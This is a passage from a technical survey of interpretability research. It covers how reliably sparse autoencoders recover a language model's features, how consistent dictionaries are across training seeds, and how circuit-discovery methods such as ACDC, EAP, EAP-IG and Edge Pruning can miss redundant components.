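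The ranking of designs also depends on how researchers train them. Korznikov and colleagues tested their four designs on *SynthSAEBench* and found TopK the best and Matryoshka the worst, with average best similarities of 0.64 and 0.31 at an L0 of 20. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who did not include TopK, found Matryoshka the best. The two teams used different scores and training settings, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso added a loss term to revive dead latents in Matryoshka SAEs. A claim that one design recovers more features than another is therefore reliable only if both were tuned well.

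### Which everyday scores track the truth

Researchers can't compute MCC or F1 for a real model, so they rely on substitute tests, many of them collected in a suite called SAEBench. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked three of these tests against known features. He built artificial versions of them and measured whether each one ranked 35 SAEs trained on *SynthSAEBench* in the same order as MCC or F1. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order.

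Sparse probing did best. It trains a classifier to detect a concept using only a few latents, on the theory that a good SAE concentrates each concept in a small number of them. For single features that the dictionary was wide enough to include, its correlation with MCC was 0.70 with one latent and 0.76 with four. With 16 latents the correlation fell to 0.49, because almost every SAE scored above 99% even though their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The test is much better at identifying bad SAEs than at telling mediocre ones from good ones.

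Targeted probe perturbation switches off a few latents and checks whether this damages the classifier for one concept more than those for related concepts. At the standard setting of ten latents, its scores had a correlation of −0.03 with MCC and −0.69 with F1.

Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two properties, such as profession and gender, and measures how much of the confusion disappears when the researcher switches off the latents for one of them. When ten latents were switched off, the score's correlation with MCC was 0.65, but 11 of the 35 trained SAEs scored higher than a perfect SAE that Chanin constructed from the true features and their true activations. With 500 latents, the correlation was −0.64, so better dictionaries tended to get worse scores. On the language model Gemma 2 2B, scores on both of these tests fell as training went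 on when 500 latents were switched off. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both tests.

Two other common scores can't be checked in this way because they need real language. In automated interpretation, one language model describes what makes a latent fire and another predicts its firing from the description. RAVEL tests whether changing some latents can alter one fact, such as the country a city is in, without altering others. Chanin tested both scores, along with sparse probing, by sabotaging an SAE in a different way. He took a public SAE for Gemma 2 2B and shuffled its dictionary directions, so that each latent fired as before but had another latent's direction. The automated interpretation score stayed at 0.790, and sparse probing barely moved, from 0.858 to 0.857. RAVEL fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

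Sparse probing and automated interpretation therefore measure when latents fire but not where they point. Probing scores can still track MCC among normally trained SAEs, presumably because training improves both. Anyone who wants to use a direction, for example to steer a model or remove a concept from it, also needs a score like RAVEL. A good RAVEL score doesn't prove recovery either, since Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs whose directions had to stay close to random starting values could match the RAVEL scores of fully trained ones.

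### How much an artificial test can show

Language models may not work like these artificial sums. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that some features may not be single directions, that nobody knows how many features or how much correlation to build in, and that real networks may contain structure nobody has thought of. They regard *SynthSAEBench* as a minimum standard. Its data satisfy the assumption that SAEs rely on, so a design that fails there is unlikely to work on a real model.

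This reply holds only if the artificial problem is no harder than the real one in other respects. Korznikov and colleagues' data don't clearly meet that condition, because their features overlap far more than those in *SynthSAEBench*. Some of the 91–93% of features that three designs missed might have been easier to find if they had overlapped less. *SynthSAEBench* is a better candidate for a favourable case, since Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that its features overlap about as much as a billion features in Gemma 2 2B. But it may be too favourable in how often its features appear. Even the rarest appear about 100,000 times during training, while a language model may have features that appear only a handful of times in an SAE's training data.

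Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also argue that their results resemble those from language models, where Matryoshka SAEs do well on SAEBench despite poor reconstruction, and classifiers trained on labelled data beat SAEs. The classifier result is good evidence, but the Matryoshka result is weaker because SAEBench includes the two tests that Chanin later advised against. Chanin's own results also depend partly on how the artificial data is generated. When he changed how often features fired or how much their strength varied, the correlation between MCC and the score for spurious correlation removal ranged from 0.90 to −0.10.

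Recovery rates and rankings should therefore not be assumed to hold for a real model. For example, Korznikov and colleagues found no advantage on Gemma 2 2B comparable to TopK's 99.9% recovery rate, and concluded that the advantage was an artefact of their simplified data. A single counterexample is enough to show that good reconstruction doesn't guarantee recovery, so that argument depends much less on realistic data. BatchTopK's dictionary is one such counterexample, even though the features were independent, linear and equal in number to the latents.

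## Whether a second run finds the same features

Because researchers cannot compare a dictionary with a language model's true features, they can instead train a second dictionary and compare it with the first. If the two runs use the same activations in the same order and differ only in the seed that sets the starting weights, any difference between the finished dictionaries comes from those weights.

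The first results, in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Braun, Taylor et al., 2024), showed that SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small with an L1 penalty learned similar directions from different seeds. The exception was a variant trained to preserve the model's final output instead of reconstructing the activations. Its directions changed greatly with the seed, which implies that many different dictionaries produce nearly the same output. Later work on larger dictionaries and the TopK design found that ordinary SAEs also disagree substantially between seeds.

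### Counting shared latents

The latents in a dictionary have no fixed order, so latent 12 in one run may correspond to latent 9,000 in another. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) pairs latents across runs one to one, as the MCC score does, once by the encoder's detectors and once by the dictionary directions. A latent counts as shared if both pairings give it the same partner and both similarities are at least 0.7.

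By this rule, two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on one layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. Two SAEs with 131,072 latents, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Wider dictionaries and a higher L0 reduced the overlap, and longer training increased it.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. On average, about 35% of the latents in a run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. If every run drew its latents from the same finite list of features, the share should eventually fall to zero.

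Some of the unshared latents have clear meanings. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a description of it scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting when it fired. The latent paired with it in the other run had a similarity to it of only 0.10. Someone who had trained only the other dictionary would probably have missed this feature.

### How the count depends on the rule

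A cosine similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46°, so a latent halfway between two perpendicular features, at 45° to each, matches both. One-to-one pairing lets it count for only one of them, but Paulo and Belrose got almost the same share of common latents when they matched each latent to its nearest counterpart instead.

Requiring the detectors to match can make a much bigger difference. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) reports results for SAEs trained on images of handwritten digits. When only dictionary directions were compared, 48% of latents had a match above 0.7 in another run. Under Paulo and Belrose's rule, which also requires the detectors to match, the same SAEs shared only 1.7% of their latents.

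Averaging the similarity between latents can make the same kind of dictionary look more stable than counting matches does. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, report an average similarity of 0.80 between paired latents in TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M. They compared only dictionary directions, used half as many latents as Paulo and Belrose, and chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement. The overall average also hides the difference between the latents that fired most often, which averaged 0.96, and those that fired least, which averaged 0.51.

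Studies disagree even on which SAE design is more stable. Paulo and Belrose found L1-trained SAEs more stable than TopK ones at the same sparsity, but Song and colleagues found the opposite. Their L1 dictionary had many latents that rarely fired, and these lowered its average stability.

### Which latents come back

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured stability for each latent separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, each with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 64. For every latent in one run, they calculated the share of the other 95 runs that contained a direction with a similarity to it of at least 0.7. They call a latent stable if at least 95% of the other runs (91 or more) contain such a direction, and unstable if at most 5% (four or fewer) do.

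The average share was about 75%, which is also the expected overlap between any two of these runs. Most latents appeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. In a comparison of designs, 52% of TopK latents were stable and 10% were unstable. An L1-trained SAE with a similar L0 had 81% stable latents and 0.3% unstable ones, but it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK.

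To test how much the unstable latents matter, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random groups of latents and measured the loss of explained variance. They also fed the damaged reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured how much worse it predicted the next token. Unstable latents fired less often than stable ones (on 0.18% of tokens versus 0.44%), so the researchers switched off four unstable latents for every stable one, which more than made up for the difference. Removing the unstable latents still had little effect on either measure, and much less than removing the stable ones.

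Both measures are averages over ordinary text, so a latent that fires once in a million tokens would hardly affect them, even if it were the only sign of a dangerous behaviour.

Most unstable latents do not look like that, however. According to automatically generated descriptions, they tend to respond to the spelling of words, such as "wr" at the start of a word. Stable latents more often respond to phrases and meanings, such as "so as to" and other expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of the descriptions of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 correctly sorted 88% of a test set of 100 into stable and unstable.

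Longer training did not remove the instability. As Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

### Two bases of one plane

Gerasimov and colleagues argue that many unstable latents are different ways of describing the same region of activation space. Suppose part of an activation vector lies in a plane and always points between 50° and 100°. One run describes it with latents at 0° and 100°, and another with latents at 50° and 150°. Each pair can reconstruct every such vector exactly with positive coefficients. For a vector of length 1 at 75°, the first run uses coefficients of 0.43 and 0.98, and the second uses 0.98 and 0.43. The closest latents from the two runs are 50° apart, a cosine similarity of 0.64, so no latent in one run has a match in the other.

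The training objective of a TopK SAE that allows two latents per input doesn't distinguish between the two pairs. An L1 penalty would favour the latents at 50° and 100°, because their coefficients for the same vector add up to 1.10, compared with 1.41 for the other pair. This may be one reason L1-trained SAEs often agree more between runs, but a smaller total doesn't show that the network uses those two directions.

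This non-uniqueness limits which claims a researcher can make. Removing the whole plane from the activations has the same effect whichever run defined it, but the effect of removing a single latent's direction depends on the run.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether this happens in GPT-2 by measuring how well the main directions spanned by one run's unstable latents captured the unstable latents of other runs. Those directions did almost as well as the other runs' own main directions. But the shared region is large, since by their measure the unstable latents effectively occupy 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for stable ones.

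A test on synthetic data gives clearer evidence that this mechanism can make latents unstable. Gerasimov and colleagues built data from 100 features in 32 dimensions and confined 20 of the features to a single plane. SAEs with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove that every unstable latent in a real model has the same cause.

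### When two dictionaries must agree

The theorem in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* covers the coefficients as well as the dictionary. Two SAEs must nearly agree on both, apart from the order and sign of the latents, if they meet four conditions:

- **Low error.** Both reconstruct practically every input well.
- **Distinct latents.** Take all the latents that fire on either of two inputs. For any coefficients $z$ on these latents, the reconstruction $Dz$ has nearly the same length as $z$:

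$$(1-\delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1+\delta)\|z\|^2.$$

- **Varied combinations.** For every latent, some pairs of inputs have that latent in common and no other. Any two latents must also appear in separate inputs that have no active latents in common.
- **Varied strengths.** When a given set of latents fires, their coefficients vary independently enough to fill a region with as many dimensions as there are latents in the set.

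Together, these conditions determine each latent's direction. A set of active latents spans a flat patch of activation space, and the data fill that patch because the latents fire at varied strengths. A second dictionary can reconstruct those data well only if it has nearly the same patch. Two patches that share exactly one latent intersect along that latent's direction, so both dictionaries must contain that direction. The plane example fails the third condition because its two latents always fire together, so no input isolates either one.

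Under the theorem, the difference between the two dictionaries shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. But on Pythia-160M, the SAEs in the paper left between 15% and 18% of the activations' squared length unexplained, so the theorem may guarantee very little there. An earlier theorem that Song and colleagues use requires perfect reconstruction and a specific set of samples. Even with 16 latents, three active at a time, that set contains 940,800 samples, far more than the 50,000 in their own experiment of that size.

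Two runs can learn the same dictionary and still activate different latents on the same input. If both dictionaries contained all four directions from the plane example, one encoder could always use the latents at 0° and 100°, and the other could always use those at 50° and 150°. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* proves a general version of this result.

The paper proposes three changes to TopK training. The coefficients can be negative, so the dictionary doesn't need separate latents for opposite directions. An extra penalty pushes latents that are active together towards being perpendicular. The encoder refines its coefficients over five steps instead of computing them in one.

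On artificial data, the three changes together raised the average similarity between runs from 0.61 to 0.999. Those data contained negative coefficients, which an ordinary TopK SAE can't represent with a single latent. On Pythia-160M, the full method had the lowest reconstruction error but slightly less agreement between runs than TopK (0.80 versus 0.81). Allowing negative coefficients without the other two changes gave the highest agreement, 0.87. The paper attributes most of the remaining disagreement to the optimizer, which would make it a search failure.

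### Making dictionaries more stable

More varied data helps separate runs find the same features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on smaller datasets with one trained on 500 million activations from Gemma 2 2B. An SAE trained on 5 million activations shared only 2% of its latents with the large run, and one trained on 50 million shared 29%. The reconstructions were already close, so a researcher who stopped training when reconstruction levelled off would do so long before the latents had settled.

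Jedryszek and Crook added a penalty on large weights. In TopK SAEs for a small language model, this raised the share of live latents common to different seeds from under 2% to about 35%. It also left roughly 90% of the latents dead. In one setting, about 1,700 of 16,384 stayed live, so the number of shared latents rose from at most 330 to about 600. The live latents were somewhat more useful for steering. Adding a latent's direction to the activations changed the model's text in the expected way in 13% of trials, up from 6%, although these figures cover only latents with a valid description. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that training a smaller dictionary would bring much of this benefit.

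Another approach is to combine runs. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from many SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief training, it explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE. Selecting latents for stability naturally makes the dictionary more stable, so other tests are more informative about its quality. On one of these, sparse probing, its score rose only from 0.656 to 0.673.

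The best evidence that a remedy can improve both stability and correctness comes from vision models. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) requires every dictionary direction to be a weighted average of real activations, with no negative weights. To keep the computation manageable, the method averages 32,000 cluster centres of the data instead of the activations themselves. A relaxed version lets each direction move a small distance away from its average. On the vision model DINOv2, the relaxed version raised the average similarity between runs from 0.54 to 0.93 and explained almost exactly as much variance as TopK.

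Fel and colleagues also ran two tests of correctness. They compared the dictionaries with the directions that three image classifiers use to tell classes apart. In the largest dictionaries, the average similarity between a direction and its nearest latent was 0.50 to 0.62 for the most relaxed version and 0.17 to 0.31 for TopK. They then made collages of four objects and checked whether some latent could detect each object. The relaxed version was right 94–96% of the time and TopK 81–83%. If all objects appeared equally often, a latent that never fired would score 56–80%, depending on the number of possible objects, so the gap is larger than it looks.

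Some of the added stability may come from a shared starting point. In the published pseudocode, every latent starts at one of the cluster centres, so runs that use the same centres start from the same dictionary whatever their seed. This doesn't affect the correctness tests, which don't depend on agreement between runs. The method may not carry over to language models, since Gerasimov and colleagues tried it on text and couldn't get competitive reconstruction.

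### What agreement can and cannot establish

If a network has one correct list of features and two dictionaries differ, at least one of them must be missing a feature or contain a false one. The difference doesn't show which dictionary is wrong, and all the features in each dictionary may still be correct.

Song and colleagues produced such cases with artificial data. When they gave an SAE 160 latents for 80 features, its average similarity to the true features was 0.95, but two runs had an average similarity of only 0.77 to each other. Each run had found the features but used its spare latents differently. With 80 latents for 800 features, the figures were 0.75 and 0.60, partly because no run had enough latents for all the features.

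In these experiments, agreement between runs was lower than recovery of the true features, and Song and colleagues suggest using agreement as a practical lower bound on recovery. That isn't safe in general, because their data didn't include features that imply other features. When one feature (the child) implies another (the parent), two runs could agree completely because both made the same error of absorbing the parent into the child's latent.

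Runs can also agree because they started from the same random seed. Members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that this was true of every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models. Other researchers had matched latents between adjacent layers of those models, and Paulo and Belrose warn that these positive results probably depend on the shared seed.

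## Extracting a circuit, and how parts of it get missed

A feature dictionary lists things a network may represent, but doesn't show which of them produce a given behaviour. Circuit searches look for the parts that produce it, but they can miss a part when another can do the same job, because disabling either one alone doesn't change the behaviour.

### Setting up the search

The researcher first chooses a narrow behaviour and writes pairs of inputs. Each pair has a clean input that calls for the behaviour and a nearly identical corrupted input that doesn't. In a much-studied task called indirect object identification (IOI), GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) corrupt such sentences by changing the second "John" to a third name, which makes "Mary" and "John" about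 equally likely completions.

The choice of prompt pair limits what the search can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Comparing the two can reveal components that identify the politician, but not components that register that the answer should be a country, because those do the same thing in both sentences.

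Next, the researcher represents the network as a graph. In a language model, the nodes are usually attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately. Each node's input is the sum of all earlier nodes' outputs, so every earlier node has an edge to it. A coarse graph can hide structure. For example, in a small model that completes Python documentation, one head does two jobs at two positions in the text. Conmy and colleagues didn't split their graph by position, so ACDC could not separate the two jobs. The nodes can also be the latents of a sparse autoencoder, but then a feature missing from the autoencoder's dictionary can't appear in the circuit.

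The researcher also needs a metric, $M$, for how strongly the network shows the behaviour. For IOI this is often the logit difference, the network's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". An alternative is the KL divergence, which measures any change in the predicted probabilities. GPT-2 Small has some heads that work against the correct answer, and the choice of metric affects whether a search finds them. When Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference, their searches missed these heads, presumably because deleting them raises the logit difference. With the KL divergence, the searches found them only at very small thresholds.

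Activation patching swaps an edge's value $e$ on the clean input $x$ for its value $e'$ on the corrupted one. The patching effect is the resulting drop in the metric:

$$\Delta_e = M(x) - M(x \mid e \leftarrow e').$$

The edge's score is this effect averaged over many pairs. According to Méloux and colleagues, exact scores require two runs of the network for each edge and pair, or about 65 million runs for GPT-2 Small with 1,000 pairs. Most newer methods therefore estimate the effect or avoid computing it.

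### Selecting the edges

ACDC, the greedy method, never restores an edge, so each edge's measured effect depends on which ones it has already removed.

Edge attribution patching (EAP), from Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, estimates all the effects at once from the slope of the metric at the clean input:

$$\hat\Delta_e = (e - e') \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial e}.$$

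This takes one run on each input and one backward pass, which computes every slope. EAP then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores. The estimate is exact only if the metric changes linearly between $e$ and $e'$. In the documentation model, the estimate accounted for 27% of the variance in the true patching effects. EAP also can't use the KL divergence from the original predictions as its metric, because that divergence is at its minimum of zero on the clean input, where every slope is therefore zero.

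Hanna and colleagues addressed the problem of zero slopes with EAP-IG, which adds a technique called integrated gradients. It averages the slope over $m$ points on the straight line from the corrupted input $x'$ to the clean one:

$$(e - e') \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial M\!\left(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\right)}{\partial e}.$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are the vectors that represent the words, since there is no sentence halfway between two others. Hanna and colleagues use five points.

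The difference between EAP and EAP-IG was large in a task where GPT-2 Small has to match a verb to its subject. EAP gave too low a score to the edge from the input to the first MLP, which the behaviour depends on. Many of the heads it selected also had no incoming edges in the circuit, so the final clean-up removed them, leaving the circuits of 100 and 200 edges empty. EAP-IG gave the edge to the first MLP a high score and avoided the problem.

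Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, treat the selection as a continuous optimization. Each edge gets a mask $z$ between 0 and 1 and carries the mixture

$$z\,e + (1 - z)\,e'.$$

Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together to keep the circuit's predictions close to the full network's, while a penalty reduces the number of edges. At the end, a cutoff such as 0.5 determines which edges are in the circuit. The objective is nonconvex, so the result can depend on the starting masks. Training had trouble reaching small circuits with masks on edges alone, so Bhaskar and colleagues added a mask for each node, which can switch off all the node's outgoing edges at once.

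On 200 IOI examples and a single GPU, ACDC took more than five hours, Edge Pruning 46 minutes and EAP 21 seconds. Edge Pruning also works on much larger models. In CodeLlama-13B, it reduced 3.9 million edges to 1,041, and the resulting circuit answered 79% of a set of logic questions correctly, while the full model answered 82%.

Whatever the method, the last step is to check faithfulness. The researcher sets every edge outside the circuit to its corrupted value, measures the metric $m$, and computes

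$$\frac{m - b'}{b - b'},$$

where $b$ and $b'$ are the full network's results on the clean and corrupted inputs. If these are 3 and 0 and the circuit scores 2.7, its faithfulness is 0.9. Hanna and colleagues aim for at least 0.85 with 1–2% of the edges.

This check is easy to weaken by accident. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, point out that most studies leave all outgoing edges of the circuit's nodes switched on, including edges the search rejected. In their experiments, this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

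### When either of two inputs is enough

Suppose two components send values $a$ and $b$ to a third, whose output is

$$\min(1, a + b).$$

Both $a$ and $b$ are 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted input. The output is 1 if at least one of them is 1, so this is an OR gate. The correct circuit contains both $a$ and $b$.

Disabling $a$ leaves the output at $\min(1, 0 + 1) = 1$, so the patching effect of $a$ is zero, and so is that of $b$. A search that ranks edges by their exact effects therefore drops both. EAP also drops both, because at the clean input $a + b = 2$, which is above the level where the output stops rising, so both slopes are zero. The faithfulness check would expose this error, because a circuit with neither input outputs 0 instead of 1.

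ACDC makes an error that the check can't detect. It deletes whichever input it tests first, because the output doesn't change. Deleting the second input would then change the output from 1 to 0, so ACDC keeps it. The resulting circuit is perfectly faithful but lacks one of the two inputs. If ACDC tests them in the opposite order, it keeps the other one. Conmy and colleagues built a tiny transformer around this function and confirmed that ACDC finds only one input.

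EAP-IG finds both inputs. As the input moves from corrupted to clean, $a$ and $b$ rise together from 0 to 1. The slope for each is 1 during the first half of the path, while $a + b$ is below 1, and 0 during the second half, so each scores the average, 0.5. Averaging over only five points gives each a score of 0.4, because the slope is 1 at the first two points and 0 at the other three.

Five points can still be too few. If the output were $\min(1, 3a + 3b)$, it would reach its maximum a sixth of the way along the path, before the first point, which is a fifth of the way along. All five slopes would then be zero, and EAP-IG would drop both inputs.

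EAP-IG succeeds in the original example because its score misestimates the patching effect, which is zero. EAP-IG changes both inputs together, while patching changes one and holds the other at 1. Integrating the slope with one input held at 1 would give zero again.

A simplified version of Edge Pruning's loss is the squared error of the output plus 0.1 times the sum of the two masks. If the masks for $a$ and $b$ start at 0.9 and 0.7, training lowers both at the same rate until they sum to slightly less than 1, at just under 0.6 and 0.4. A cutoff of 0.5 then keeps only $a$. If the starting values are swapped, it keeps only $b$. All pairs of masks with that sum have the same loss, so the solution isn't unique and a better optimizer wouldn't help.

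Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, ran the actual method on a toy OR gate and also found that the initial masks affected which input survived. Bhaskar and colleagues describe the size and faithfulness of their circuits as very consistent across initializations, but two circuits can match on both and still contain different edges.

Researchers can catch the missing input with a different test, in which they disable the circuit rather than everything outside it. If the circuit contains only $a$, the network still outputs 1 through $b$, which shows that the circuit is incomplete. A stricter version requires the circuit and the full network to respond the same way to any further deletion, but there are far too many combinations of deletions to try them all.

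### More accurate scores

*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) makes the fast scores more accurate. It studies attribution patching, which applies EAP's estimate to whole components, and finds that most of the error comes from curvature in the network outside the component. Its correction adds the next term of the Taylor expansion, which accounts for how the slope changes. If this term is large relative to the original estimate, that estimate is probably unreliable.

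In GPT-2 Small, one head that detects repeated words ranked 7th by its true effect on IOI but only 27th by attribution patching. The warning flagged it, and the correction raised it to 12th. But the correction can overshoot when the clean and corrupted activations are far apart. In Pythia-410M, it increased the average IOI error for the five most important components from 22% to 47%. Splitting the change in activations into five smaller steps reduced the error to 18%.

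*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) calls EAP-IG the state of the art but shows that it can rank edges in the wrong order. Suppose an input $x$ rises from 0 to 1. One edge carries $x^2$, and the next node squares that value. A second edge carries $x$, and the next node multiplies it by 0.8. The output is the sum of the two results. Patching the first edge lowers the output by 1 and patching the second lowers it by 0.8, but with enough interpolation steps EAP-IG scores them 0.67 and 0.8.

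The error arises because EAP-IG weights every point on the path equally, even though the first edge's value changes mostly near the end. Wu and colleagues' method, CEAP, multiplies each slope by the change in the edge's value over that step. They prove that this score ranks edges correctly whenever the output is a sum of separate branches, as it is here.

Zhang and Wang's correction cannot find the inputs to an OR gate, because even a perfect estimate of their effect would be zero. They acknowledge that the correction does nothing to ensure completeness. Like EAP-IG, CEAP moves the whole input and gives each input of the OR gate a score of 0.5.

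### When both inputs are needed

If the output is instead

$$\max(0, a + b - 1),$$

it is 1 when both inputs are active and 0 if either is missing. This is an AND gate. Disabling either input has an effect of 1, so exact patching, EAP and ACDC all keep both.

Learned masks can fail here. With the same simplified loss as before, suppose the two masks start with a sum below 1. The output is then zero and small changes to the masks don't affect it, so the penalty pushes both masks to zero. The loss ends at 1, although keeping both inputs would give about 0.2. This search failure happens from half of all possible starting points. Edge Pruning raises its sparsity target gradually from zero, which should make this failure less likely.

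Every test so far has put corrupted values into a clean run, which researchers call noising. Denoising does the reverse by restoring one clean value in a corrupted run. Noising shows which parts are necessary for the behaviour, and denoising shows which are sufficient to bring it back. For the OR gate, restoring either input raises the output from 0 to 1, so denoising finds both inputs, whereas noising finds neither. For the AND gate, restoring one input doesn't change the output because the other is still corrupted.

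AND gates also arise when one component depends on an earlier one. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Noising shows that the head and the neuron are both necessary. Denoising finds only the neuron, because the neuron's clean value already includes the head's contribution. A researcher who used only denoising could wrongly conclude that the head plays no part.

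Chen and colleagues run the search with both noising and denoising and compare the results. They classify edges that appear only under noising as parts of AND gates, edges that appear only under denoising as parts of OR gates, and edges that appear under both as independent contributions. In GPT-2 Small's IOI circuit, the edges into an OR gate came almost entirely from heads with the same function, which fits the idea that OR gates connect interchangeable parts. The edges into an AND gate usually came from heads with different functions.

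The classification depends on how many edges each search keeps. If the noising circuit is much larger than the other, some independent edges appear only in the noising circuit, and Chen and colleagues' rule mislabels them as parts of AND gates. To reduce this problem, the researchers give both circuits the same number of edges, but this doesn't guarantee correct labels.

For ACDC and Edge Pruning, searching in both directions produced circuits no more faithful than those from noising alone, as expected, because a faithful circuit needs only one input to each OR gate. But disabling the circuits found by searching in both directions damaged the behaviour more than disabling noising-only circuits of the same size, so they probably included more of the redundant parts.

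### Backup components and self-repair

In language models, the redundant part may be nearly inactive until another part stops working. GPT-2 Small completes IOI sentences partly through "name mover" heads, which copy the correct name to the output. When researchers disable one, a backup head that normally contributes little takes over some of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study of this self-repair, also known as the Hydra effect, in which the backup compensated for about 70% of what was lost.

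Self-repair can distort the ranking of components. If a head adds 1.0 to the score of the correct answer and its backup restores 0.7 when the head is disabled, the score falls by only 0.3. The head then ranks below one that contributes 0.4 and has no backup. Heimersheim and Nanda note that the original head usually remains visible because the repair is incomplete, but a search with a strict threshold could still delete it.

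It isn't obvious whether the backup belongs in the circuit. A researcher can reasonably leave it out when explaining how the network normally completes the sentence, but not when trying to remove the behaviour, because the backup would restore much of that behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda acknowledge that backups don't fit well with the usual definition of a circuit.

Redundancy can also make one mechanism look like several. Bayat Makou and colleagues argue that small differences between inputs can lead a greedy search to different routes for the same computation.

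### What replaces a disabled activation

Researchers can set an activation to zero or to its average over a dataset instead of using a corrupted activation. The choice of replacement can make a component look important when it is unrelated to the behaviour.

Suppose a component outputs $c = 5$ on every input, and a later component computes $\max(0, a + c - 5)$, where $a$ is 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Setting $c$ to zero on the clean input lowers the output from 1 to 0, so $c$ looks as important as $a$. Replacing $c$ with its corrupted or average value changes nothing, because both are 5. The network depends on $c$, but $c$ carries no information about the behaviour.

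Replacing activations with zeros can also push a network into a state it never reaches in normal use. In the documentation model, ACDC kept 177 edges when it used zeros and 98 when it used corrupted activations at the same threshold. The larger circuit also reproduced the behaviour less well. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, uses noising by default, with the preferred answer as the clean input and the rejected one as the corrupted input. It offers zeros for cases where there is no such pair, with a warning that they take the model outside its normal range.

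Averages are usually closer to normal activity but can also be unrealistic. If an activation is always either +1 or −1, its average may be 0, a value it never takes. Hanna and colleagues still expect averages to give results similar to corrupted inputs in practice. Researchers can also create the corrupted input by adding random noise to the word vectors. Heimersheim and Nanda caution that if the noise is slightly too weak, the model may still give the right answer, which leaves nothing for denoising to restore.

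Corrupted activations have the opposite weakness to zeros, because they hide any component that does the same thing on the original and corrupted inputs. Conmy and colleagues found this in two small transformers compiled from known programs, one of which reverses a list. Some components in these networks depend only on an item's position, which is the same in both inputs. ACDC missed those components unless the researchers also scrambled the position information in the corrupted input. When it used zeros instead, ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly.

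## Testing circuits against known answers and repeated runs

The OR and AND gates show how a search can miss part of a circuit, but not how often this happens in a complete transformer. Researchers build transformers with known circuits so they can count a search's misses and false discoveries.

### Building a network with a known circuit

Tracr, a tool by Lindner and colleagues, compiles a program into a transformer's weights. The programmer writes in RASP, a small language whose operations match what attention heads and MLPs can do. At each position in a text, one such program computes the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For "xacx", the outputs are 1, ½, ⅓ and ½. In the compiled network, an MLP writes 1 wherever the letter is "x" and 0 elsewhere, and an attention head averages these numbers over all positions up to the current one. The path through that MLP and that head is the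 circuit, because nothing else in the network contributes to the output.

ACDC recovered two compiled circuits perfectly when Conmy and colleagues replaced activations with zeros. This result may overstate how well ACDC works on ordinary networks. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out that most weights and activations in a compiled network are exactly zero and that none of its features are in superposition. They therefore trained networks by gradient descent to follow a chosen circuit.

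The researchers train the network using activation patching. They replace one component's activations with those from another input and make the same swap at the matching step of the program. Training penalizes any difference between the two outputs. In the letter-counting example, they could run the network on "xacx" and swap in the MLP's activations from "aaaa". The program would then output 0 at every position, so the network would be penalized for any other output.

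These swaps test only the components the researchers matched to a step of the program. Suppose a network should compute $3x + 2$ with a single component. That component could output $3x$ while two others output $x$ and $-x$, which cancel. The network would give the right answer under every swap of the first component, but swapping either of the others would change the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a second penalty for any change in output caused by swapping an unmatched component. Without it, some components outside the intended circuit had large effects, so the known answer would have been wrong.

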